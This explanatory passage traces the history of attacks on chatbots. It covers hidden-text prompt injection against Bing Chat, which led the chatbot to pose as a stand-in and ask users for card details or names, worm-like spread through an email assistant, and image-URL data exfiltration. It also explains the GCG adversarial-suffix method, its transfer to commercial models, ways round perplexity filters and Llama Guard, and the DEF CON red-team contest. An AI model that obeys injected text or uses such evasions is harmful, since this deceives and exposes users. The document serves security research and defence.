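In February the researchers had no access to Bing Chat, so they built imitation applications around text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and gave it simulated tools. In one application, the model looked up Einstein on a doctored copy of his Wikipedia page and gave his correct date of birth in a pirate accent, a harmless change that made it obvious the attack had worked.

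Other simulations were more worrying. An email assistant read a message that told it to send the same message to everyone in the address book, and it did. The three contacts were invented, but with real ones the message could have spread from one assistant to the next, like a computer worm. In another test, the model saved the attacker's text in its long-term notes. After the researchers reset it, the model behaved normally until they asked it to recall the previous conversation. It then read the notes and came under the attacker's control again.

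The February version covered only two commercial products, ChatGPT with an article pasted into it and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. A comment hidden in one file could change what Copilot suggested in another, though the effect was much weaker in larger programs.

The researchers gained access to Bing Chat after releasing the paper. In Microsoft's Edge browser, users could let the chatbot read the page they had open. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* describes a test page with invisible text instructing the chatbot to talk like a pirate and find out the user's real name. When someone opened a chat beside this page, the chatbot said the regular Bing was offline and it was filling in. In another demonstration, it offered to place an order and asked for the user's credit card details.

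The May version of the paper added more tests on Bing Chat and on imitation applications that used GPT-4. One hidden text made Bing Chat deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Another contained only an instruction not to use the New York Times as a source, but Bing Chat also told the user that the newspaper had lost its credibility. It then searched for evidence and cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge, which had nothing to do with the accuracy of its reporting. Some texts made the chatbot time out or return links without an answer. One attack worked even though the researchers had written the main instruction in Base64, an encoding that had also helped jailbreakers get past refusals.

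Greshake and colleagues tested these attacks on the real Bing Chat, but only against themselves. To avoid harming anyone, they put no instructions on public pages that Bing could retrieve for other people, and instead opened files from their own computers in the browser. Their tests therefore did not show that a planted page could rank high enough in search results to reach another user. They believed it could, and pointed out that people had already put messages to Bing Chat on their personal websites. They could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, which connected models to more tools.

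The researchers also did not measure an attack success rate. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that they ran most of their experiments by hand, on testbeds they had built themselves. They reported that their texts often worked at the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill was needed. Their paper is good evidence that the attack was possible and easy to write, but it does not show how often the attack would succeed.

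The researchers told OpenAI and Microsoft about the problem. Microsoft told Vice that it was taking action and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. It also stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on the hosting service used for the pirate demonstration, but an attacker could still use another host.

A later repair was more thorough. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on a security blog, describes how injected text could make the chatbot leak data through images. When a reply contains an image, the user's browser fetches it from the web address the model wrote. The injected text could make the model put parts of the conversation in an image address on the attacker's server, which would receive them with the request. In June 2023 Microsoft fixed this, apparently by letting the browser load images from only a few trusted addresses. The model might still have followed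 the injected text, but the browser would no longer have sent the data to the attacker.

### Why refusing harmful requests does not help

The person chatting with Bing while the pirate page was open was the victim of the attack and had asked for nothing unusual, unlike someone typing the DAN prompt. The hidden texts also worked without raising a forbidden topic. Many legitimate services ask for a customer's name, and a model has no general reason to avoid discussing the Nobel Prize.

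Filters can miss the attack for the same reason. Bing Chat seemed to check what users typed and what the model replied, but not the pages it read. In the Einstein example, a filter for dangerous content would have found none in the question or the answer.

A single planted text can also affect everyone whose assistant reads the page, whereas a jailbreak usually affects only the conversation of the person who types it. Users cannot be expected to catch every case, since much of what the assistant fetches never appears on their screens.

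### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which exploits the way programs send commands to a database in the language SQL. A website might look up customers by name by pasting whatever a visitor types into the middle of a command. A visitor can type a character that marks the end of the name, followed by their own command, and the database will run it.

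The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it:

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?

The database determines what to do from this line alone. The name arrives separately and fills the gap, so even if a visitor types a valid SQL command, the database only looks for a customer with that name.

The two attacks have a similar cause. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) gives the example of a program that joins the instruction "translate the following text into French" to a stranger's text, which may contain its own instruction. In March 2023 OpenAI published its format for marking which passages came from the developer, the user and the model. Vice reported that OpenAI's developers hoped this would help to "mitigate and eventually solve injections".

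But such markers are only more text for the model to read, so they are weaker than a parameterised query. Even perfect markers would not fully solve the problem, because an assistant must let a page influence its answer, whereas a database can treat a name purely as data. Sometimes the user even wants the assistant to follow instructions it finds, such as the steps in a software manual. Whether a sentence should count as a command therefore depends partly on what the user wants, so a rule based only on the sentence's source can't fully settle it.

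In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He called the comparison between the two attacks dangerous because it leads people to expect the same kind of fix. He explained that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and that "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train models to prioritise the real instructions, or try to detect attacks, but these methods impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He saw a good chance that nobody would ever properly fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

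David C proposed treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy but cannot fully fix a language model, so he advised them to limit what it can do. While it reads a stranger's email, for example, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. He also recommended keeping logs to catch failed attempts, and warned against relying on lists of banned phrases, because an attacker can always reword the text. If the remaining risk is still too great, a language model may be the wrong tool.

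He feared that language models would repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and better practices followed only after a decade of break-ins. Companies were now building language models into most of their applications, and AI agents had already been involved in thefts and intrusions.

The events of 2023 mostly support this advice. Liu got past the block on his first prompt just by changing his approach, while the restriction on images worked whatever the model wrote, because the browser enforced it. But limiting a model's powers cannot prevent every harm. When the researchers tested Bing Chat, it could do little more than search the web and reply, yet hidden text still made it ask for a credit card number.

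## The automated suffix attack of July 2023

People wrote the DAN prompts and the hidden instructions for Bing Chat by hand. Attacking image classifiers had long been easier, because a program could follow the gradient to an image that the network misclassified. In July 2023, researchers published a program that attacked chat models in much the same way. Its output also worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters the researchers had never seen.

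### The conjecture of June 2023

A month earlier, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, had asked whether safety training would hold up against computer-optimised text. They used each of two published search methods, ARCA and GBDA, to choose up to 30 tokens in a conversation to make a model produce a toxic phrase. ARCA, the more effective method, succeeded in up to 84% of cases with GPT-2, which had no safety training, but in at most 8% with Vicuna, whose developers had fine-tuned it to avoid such output. Vicuna is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run or modify the model.

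These results could have meant that Vicuna was robust, or that the attacks were weak. To find out, the researchers tried the attacks on problems that they knew had a solution. They used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but if there is an open bracket just before the name, it may produce a closing bracket instead. They then tested whether each method could find any text with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA failed on more than two thirds. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

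Attacks through pictures were far more successful. Some chat models accept images, which they convert into the same kind of internal numbers that represent words. Carlini and colleagues adjusted the pixels with the standard gradient method and got toxic output every time from all four open models they tried. They conjectured that a better search over text might do the same, but could not prove it, because the numbers a picture produces need not match any words a person could type.

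### How the search works

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, introduced a better search method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that mostly looks like nonsense.

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that raised the probability of an opening in which the model agrees and repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how the film ends". As experiments by Wei and colleagues had suggested, a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. Repeating the request matters because a suffix that changed the subject, by asking for a joke, would also make "Sure" a likely first word. The probability of a complete forbidden answer would be a poor target, because there are many acceptable ways to word an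 answer and each request needs a different one.

Write r for the request, s for the suffix and t for the wanted opening, which consists of the tokens t₁ to t_H. The model gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it, so the probability of the whole opening is a product:

p(t | r, s) = p(t₁ | r, s) × p(t₂ | r, s, t₁) × … × p(t_H | r, s, t₁, …, t_{H−1}).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product. It is zero if the model is certain to begin with the opening, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely. To get one suffix that works for many requests and on several models, the attacker adds up the losses:

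minimise over s the sum, over all requests j and models m, of −log p_m(tⱼ | rⱼ, s).

With a picture, the attacker would now follow the gradient, but tokens cannot change by small amounts. The model first represents each token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and a 0 everywhere else. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if a small amount of another token were mixed in, but a prompt cannot contain a token that is 99% "lamp" and 1% "river". The attacker has to replace the whole token, and that step is so large that the gradient's prediction is often wrong.

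This restriction to real words causes much of the difficulty. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, dropped it by feeding arbitrary numbers directly into Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. Their attack took about nine steps on average to get the opening they wanted, and it succeeded with every request. But an outsider cannot do this to a chatbot that accepts only text.

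Trying every possible replacement without using the gradient would take 640,000 trials to change a single token, given a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. GCG uses the gradient only to choose which replacements to try.

Suppose the vocabulary has just four words, "lamp", "river", "seven" and "green", and the suffix has two places. The search starts from "lamp lamp", with a loss of 9.0. For each place, it keeps the two replacements that the gradient ranks best and tries them on the model. The numbers here are invented:

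| Replacement | Predicted change in loss | Loss when tried |
|---|---|---|
| "river" in first place | −2.1 | 9.4 |
| "green" in first place | −1.5 | 7.2 |
| "seven" in second place | −3.0 | 8.1 |
| "green" in second place | −0.2 | 8.8 |

"Seven" in second place scored better on the gradient, but "green" in first place does better in the trial, so the suffix becomes "green lamp". The chance of the wanted opening has risen from about 1 in 8,100 to 1 in 1,340. The program then computes a new gradient and repeats the process.

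At each step in the experiments, the program shortlisted 256 tokens for each of the suffix's 20 positions, tried 512 of these replacements at random and kept the best. It ran 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 trials. Testing every possible replacement for a single step would take more than twice as many. When the suffix had to work for many requests, the program started with one request and added the next only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

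Little of this was new. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differed mainly in choosing one position in the suffix beforehand and trying replacements only there. In the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023), one of GCG's inventors, called the method about the simplest thing one could do with a gradient. Zou and colleagues suspected that nobody had managed such an attack before because earlier researchers mostly attacked text classifiers. In that work an attack has to preserve the meaning of the text, so adding a string of junk would prove little.

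### Success on the open models

To measure success, the researchers wrote a test set called AdvBench. It has 500 harmful strings, which the model must reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful requests, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts. They attacked the smallest versions of Vicuna and Llama 2, with white-box access to both. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
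|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 25 | 88 | 3 | 57 |
| One suffix per request | 95 | 99 | 45 | 56 |
| One suffix for 25 requests | 96 | 100 | 36 | 88 |
| The same suffix on 100 new requests | 98 | 98 | 35 | 84 |

The bottom row matters most in practice because an attacker can run the search once and reuse the suffix on requests that were not used in the search, which makes it a universal jailbreak. Vicuna was so easy to attack that the older method did as well as GCG, whose advantage shows mainly on Llama 2.

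### Transfer to commercial chatbots

The white-box results alone would not have worried OpenAI or Google, which keep their parameters secret. But Zou and colleagues also optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, in one run together with two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight model, and then simply pasted them into requests to commercial models. They tested 388 requests. The success rates, again in per cent, were:

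| Model | Request alone | Asked to start with "Sure, here's" | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The last column is the fairest measure of what a patient attacker could achieve, but it does not show how well any single suffix worked. The PaLM 2 figures also somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, because the researchers generated eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them complied.

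Optimising the suffixes for longer did not always help. After a certain point, the loss on the open models kept falling slowly while success on the commercial ones declined, a pattern that resembles overfitting. One of the researchers also reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them answered.

Claude 2 resisted the attack best. Zou and colleagues thought a filter in its chat interface might partly explain this, and they got past the filter in at least one case by first playing a word game with the model.

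### Why suffixes might transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial images could transfer between networks, but those networks did the same narrow task. Nobody had a settled explanation of why a string tuned on Vicuna also worked on PaLM 2.

The attack may transfer because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. That makes it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and image attacks transfer well between a model and its copies. This would fit the high success rate on GPT-3.5. If it is the main cause, the lower rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 do not show that newer models are more robust. Zou and colleagues suggested testing the idea by making similar copies of those models and attacking them. But Kolter pointed out that it does not explain the attack's success on models from other companies. He also dismissed the suggestion that similar architecture was responsible.

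Kolter thought shared pretraining data was the most likely cause. Image research has found that some networks learn patterns that mean nothing to people but help predict the label, and that different networks trained on similar data learn the same patterns. Strings that look like junk may likewise carry meaning for any model trained on the internet. Some suffixes did contain readable fragments, and one recurring phrase resembled a trick that jailbreakers had already found by hand. Kolter was clear that all of this was hypothesis.

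Later researchers looked inside the models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. They relied on an earlier discovery, the "refusal direction". Average a model's internal activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

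v = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless).

Adding the refusal direction v to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse it, and subtracting v from those for a harmful request makes refusal less likely. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ is the activation with the suffix added, the suffix's "push" is a·v − a′·v, which measures how far it moves the activation away from refusal. Suffixes with a large push tended to work on other requests and other models. Requests that barely activated the refusal direction without a suffix were also easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests had little effect on whether a suffix transferred from one to the other.

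Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced the effect to the last few tokens before the reply, which the chat software adds automatically. A successful suffix dominates the information that flows into those tokens, and the most universal suffixes dominate it most. Weakening this flow at least halved the attack's success, with little loss of the model's usefulness.

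Both studies show a good deal about which suffixes work but less about why models that different companies trained separately share the weakness, so Kolter's guess about the data is still unconfirmed.

### How reliable the transfer was

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the transfer experiment on 13 open models and got much weaker results. They made three suffixes for each combination of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. The suffixes did not increase harmful answers on versions of Llama 2, Starling and Google's Gemma. Suffixes optimised on the smaller Llama 2 did not transfer to the larger one. When the researchers ran the search directly on the larger Llama 2, harmful answers rose by only four percentage points on average.

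The models that resisted the suffixes had all been trained on comparisons between better and worse replies. Vicuna and others trained only to imitate examples of good replies refused harmful requests fairly reliably when no suffix was attached, but adding one easily made them comply.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Meade and colleagues chose a more varied set of requests because 25 of those in AdvBench contained the word "bomb". They also had a separate model judge whether each answer was harmful. The earlier score relied on matching phrases, so it could count a useless answer as a success if it did not sound like a refusal. Meade and colleagues still reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI might have patched by then.

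The two papers are compatible. Zou and colleagues showed that transferable suffixes exist, and for the suffixes made on Vicuna alone they reported the better of two. Meade and colleagues showed that most runs of the method do not produce a transferable suffix. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to use GCG as a standard test, since a failed run proves little about the model. An attacker is less affected, because he needs only one good suffix and can copy it from somebody else.

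### Reactions from the press and the companies

The New York Times covered the paper on the day of its release, in a story that began on the front page of the next day's business section. Metz (2023) stressed that the researchers had used open models to attack closed ones, at a time when people were criticising Meta for giving its models away. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also worked at Google, called the paper "a game changer" that might force the industry to rethink its guardrails. Kolter told the newspaper that there was no obvious solution.

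The researchers had told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic beforehand. Anthropic said it was looking for ways to block such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". OpenAI said it was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google said it would keep improving the guardrails in its chatbot Bard.

Zou and colleagues released their code and some suffixes but held others back. They argued that any dedicated team could find the method, and that manual jailbreaks were already so common that publication added little harm. They also expected the companies to block the examples in the paper. Schneier on Security's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* explained that this would not be enough, because OpenAI could patch the one string everybody had seen, but there were "infinitely more where that came from".

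In a December 2023 talk, Kolter said he knew of no change the companies had made except a rule blocking the exact string from the press coverage. He also demonstrated another suffix live on GPT-3.5, and it worked on the first attempt. About two months before the talk, the attacks had briefly stopped working because ChatGPT would begin an answer and then withdraw it. Kolter believed, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had added a moderation model and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use.

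He did not think this was unreasonable. A chatbot that gives a dubious tutorial on hotwiring a car does little damage. He worried more about models that process text from strangers, because the same search could automate the prompt injection that Greshake and colleagues had done by hand.

### Filters for improbable text

GCG's suffixes have an obvious weakness, which is that hardly anyone writes like that. A language model can measure how improbable a text is by its perplexity. For a text of n tokens, this is

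exp( −(1/n) × the sum of log p(each token | the tokens before it) ).

If the model gives every token a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Junk suffixes score far higher than ordinary sentences, so a filter can reject any prompt above a threshold. Neel Jain and colleagues tested several such simple defences soon after GCG appeared. According to Schwinn and colleagues, Jain's results suggested that filters might work better for language models than they had for images. Other researchers proposed making small random changes to a prompt's characters, which often breaks a suffix, or having a model check its own answer for harm.

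A perplexity filter means that an attacker must evade the filter as well as the model's safeguards, but this is still possible. Zou and colleagues noted that detectors had failed throughout image research because attackers optimised against the detector and the classifier together. An attack called BEAST builds its suffix from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, which keeps perplexity low. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that BEAST got past their perplexity filter on a random sample of texts. The filter's threshold also cannot be very strict, since honest users' prompts include error messages, part numbers and misspellings.

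One early defence came with a mathematical guarantee. It cut the prompt into every possible substring and refused to answer if a checking model found any of them harmful. One substring would always be the original request, however long the suffix, so the defence was at least as good as the checker. The guarantee was correct, but it assumed that the attacker would state the request openly. Schwinn and colleagues got round the defence by making the request itself sound harmless and leaving the suffix to supply the harmful meaning.

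In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a model that judges whether a conversation is safe. Kolter's team ran GCG on it the same day and found a string that made it label anything safe. Kolter acknowledged that Meta had not designed Llama Guard to withstand this kind of attack, and that such defences make an attack considerably harder when the attacker cannot see the filter.

### Larger models and more spending on defence

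Howe and colleagues tested whether robustness improves as models grow, as many other abilities have. They used two families of open models, Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of their tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one, so nobody had to judge what counts as harmful. They attacked the models with GCG, BEAST and a control that tried random tokens.

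Larger models without safety training were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. Giving the attacker more computing power steadily raised its success rate in every model family and task.

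They then gave the models repeated rounds of adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. They also resisted the attack better when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through. No model reliably resisted the attack when the string came at the beginning, a position not used in training.

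To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spent more. The relation was roughly

attacker's cost ∝ (defender's cost)ᵏ, with k below 1 for every model size.

If k were 0.5, for example, a defender who quadrupled their resources would only force the attacker to double theirs. The attacker therefore had the advantage throughout. But the initial resources needed for an attack rose with the size of the model, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it.

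That last step is an extrapolation from tests of one kind of defence, mostly on classifiers, the largest of which were small by commercial standards. In the one test with chat models, which had to refuse harmful questions, larger models resisted attacks better, but these models had already had safety training.

The results also depend on how good the attacks are. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, warned that tests using only automated attacks probably overestimate robustness, since skilled human attackers still did better. Other researchers had come close to 100% success by combining a handwritten prompt with an automated search. In June 2026 Willison still wondered whether Anthropic had ever successfully dealt with this class of attack, and pointed to its separate safety classifiers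 as the relevant work.

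## The DEF CON public test of August 2023 and the first government rules

About two weeks after Zou and colleagues published their suffix attack, more than 2,000 people attacked eight companies' language models at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. The companies had agreed to the attacks, which were part of the Generative Red Team Challenge. Until then, AI companies had done most of their red teaming in private. The White House supported the event, and over the following year adversarial testing appeared in official documents in the United States and the European Union.

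### How ChatGPT nearly stopped the event

AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that runs part of DEF CON, organised the challenge with two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. AI Village's founder, Sven Cattell, writes in its *Generative Red Team Recap* that he began planning the challenge in August 2022. He first intended it for image generators but switched to text because disturbing pictures affect people more strongly than disturbing text.

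A few companies were interested in the public test until ChatGPT came out. Its users then publicised so many harmful answers that the industry felt under attack, and company lawyers and press officers suspected the hackers of wanting to join in. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel it.

SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, revived the plan with a trial for college students at the South by Southwest festival in March, where Cattell met an official from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The companies became much more interested after the trial, and the office's support helped them reach an agreement. The White House announced the event on 4 May, when President Biden and Vice President Harris met leading AI companies. ChatGPT's popularity probably explains why the White House wanted such an event, though it had initially frightened the companies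 away.

Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI were the first to agree to supply models, and Cohere and Meta joined later. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. Alan Mislove (2023), assistant director of the White House office, explained in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the office gave technical advice on the design. The organisers based the challenges on the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out non-binding principles on matters such as privacy and discrimination.

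### Twenty-one challenges in fifty minutes

Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops and could attempt any of 21 challenges. The platform hid which company's model was answering. NPR's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) compares the display to the board in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a particular group earned 50.

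Some challenges resembled ordinary hacking. In one, the model was supposed to keep a credit card number hidden. In another, it played a company's systems administrator, and the participant had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. Many others needed no intrusion, such as making the model get a sum wrong, invent a law or describe an imaginary mountain range as real.

Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted their conversations. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, a panel of independent judges reviewed the accepted submissions and awarded points. The top three participants each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the necessary cultural background.

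The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 were accepted. That is about 15% of all conversations and 42% of submissions, although the slides give the latter as 45.39%.

### Failures from ordinary questions

The organisers published their analysis in 2024. The success rates below come from ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, and the conversation counts come from the slides.

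| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Do a sum wrongly | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than others | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

More than half of the submissions also succeeded in the credit card and administrator challenges.

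Asking a question with a false premise was the most reliable way to get a false answer. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the model wrote about its "large reserves of high-quality iron ore". A chat model's training favours replies that fit the question and please the user over replies that correct a false premise.

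By contrast, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, as Liu had done with Bing Chat six months earlier, failed in all 580 attempts. If the attempts were a fair sample, the true success rate was probably below about 0.5%. This was the best-known wording and the easiest for companies to train against, so the result does not show that the models could resist prompt injection in general.

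Accounts differ on how well role play worked. ITPro Today reports that the models mostly resisted familiar versions, such as being asked to play an evil twin. But the organisers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role play and requests for a story among the successful strategies. Both could be true if companies had trained their models against well-known characters but not against fiction in general.

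The organisers also found that a user who spoke with authority about a subject could get the model to agree with a mistake. They pointed out that people often give a chatbot their opinions and personal details for context, much as a hacker would to manipulate someone, so a user might steer a model towards a wrong answer by accident. Chowdhury, who co-founded Humane Intelligence and led the design of the challenges, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe.

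Successful attempts did not need long conversations. Cattell found that accepted conversations averaged 8.68 turns, compared with 10.29 for all conversations, and some of the best submissions had only one turn.

Reassuringly, when users wrote something aggressive, the models usually matched its tone without making it more extreme, and in a few cases they calmed the conversation down.

### What the numbers can support

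The percentages cover only conversations that participants chose to submit, so they are not attack success rates and depend partly on how well people could tell whether they had won. People may disagree about whether a model has excused a human rights violation, whereas anyone can check a sum. The 20% for the human rights challenge could mean that the models were robust, that participants submitted weak cases, or both. The base of the percentages is also uncertain, because ITPro Today gives 2,702 as the total number of submissions, while the slides give it as the number accepted.

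The data also cannot show which company's model was safest, because the published conversations did not name the supplier and the suppliers had not entered comparable products. Some provided research models with little safety training and others provided complete systems with additional safeguards, so the combined results do not describe any one system that customers used.

Despite its size, the test also produced few conversations for each combination of model and challenge. Eight models and 21 challenges make 168 combinations, with an average of about 104 conversations each. That is enough to find a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 20, but it gives only about a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs in one out of 10,000. The conversations were also spread very unevenly, with 2,350 about the credit card and only 191 about inconsistent treatment of groups.

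The event is therefore good evidence that several kinds of failure were common in mid-2023 and easy to cause, even for people without special training. It is poor evidence about rare failures. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, states that red teaming can prove that weaknesses exist but not that there are none.

### Crowds and expert teams

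The main advantage of testing with a crowd is that it tries a wider variety of things, including some that a small team of security engineers would be unlikely to think of. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that Carlos Moreno, a participant from Oklahoma, used his session to explore how students there might use chatbots in disputes over the teaching of history.

Language is another example. In one comparison from a later contest in Singapore, getting a model to reveal a secret phrase took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but a single plain question worked immediately in Khmer. An expert team without a Khmer speaker would have missed this weakness. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) suggests that models may understand less in languages with little training data, and so fail to recognise what they should protect.

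Expert red teams have more time and better access than public ones. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six cases of red teaming, including DEF CON. Participants in the crowdsourced exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to choose problems they could solve quickly. Two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months, and experts sometimes worked on versions of a model without its safeguards. Experts could also examine subjects unsuitable for a public event. Cattell wanted challenges appropriate for the teenagers who attend DEF CON, and none of the 21 was about weapons.

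People can test models more thoroughly in a public contest if they have more time. In a later contest, which the US government's standards institute, NIST, helped to analyse, just over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and at least one attempt worked on every model. They averaged roughly 600 attempts each, whereas the average DEF CON participant had fewer than eight conversations.

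### Publicity or security

Some security experts doubted from the start that the event would make the models much safer. In an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2023), Gary McGraw, a security veteran, warned against pretending that anyone could "sprinkle some magic security dust" on finished systems. Bruce Schneier of Harvard expected participants to find new, hard problems more than solutions.

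Feffer and colleagues argued more broadly that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures regulators. They thought red teaming was useful, and in all six cases they studied it had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But none of the six led a developer to withhold a model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

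Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). They valued the events as public education, but objected that the public could only test existing systems and had no say in what companies built.

The organisers also justified the event as education. Cattell had hoped to bring more people into AI security, which requires knowledge of two difficult subjects. They brought 220 students to Las Vegas, many from groups that seldom influence a technology early on. Chowdhury welcomed private testing but said that public events captured a wider range of views than a professional red team.

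These are good reasons to hold such an event, but they do not show that it improved security. AI Village later conceded much of the criticism, writing on the page for its third event, *Generative Red Team 3*, that the 2023 contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws" and that vendors had trouble using the findings at scale.

The organisers changed the format in 2024. Participants tested one open model, OLMo, against a document describing how it was meant to behave, and earned money for reporting where it behaved differently. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people prepared 200 reports and received a total of $7,400. The new format was less of a spectacle, but developers can act more easily on a documented flaw than on a winning conversation.

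Cattell went further in "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", a chapter of DEF CON's first *Hackers' Almanack*. He wrote that red teaming is supposed to find unknown problems, whereas standard tests look for known ones, but that governments were using the term for a set of evaluations run before release. He also argued that no team could think of every use of a model. He recommended permanent programmes that would let anyone report a flaw and would pay for good reports. Since nobody could make attacks impossible, he wrote, the aim should be to make them expensive and short-lived.

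### Adversarial testing in official documents

On 21 July 2023, before the conference, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September. The companies promised internal and external red teaming for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This promise covered only new models more powerful than the best then available.

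Mislove presented the DEF CON event as in line with these commitments. However, the commitments set no minimum amount of testing and no penalty for breaking them. The companies intended to keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The administration that obtained the commitments left office in January 2025, and they remain voluntary in late 2026.

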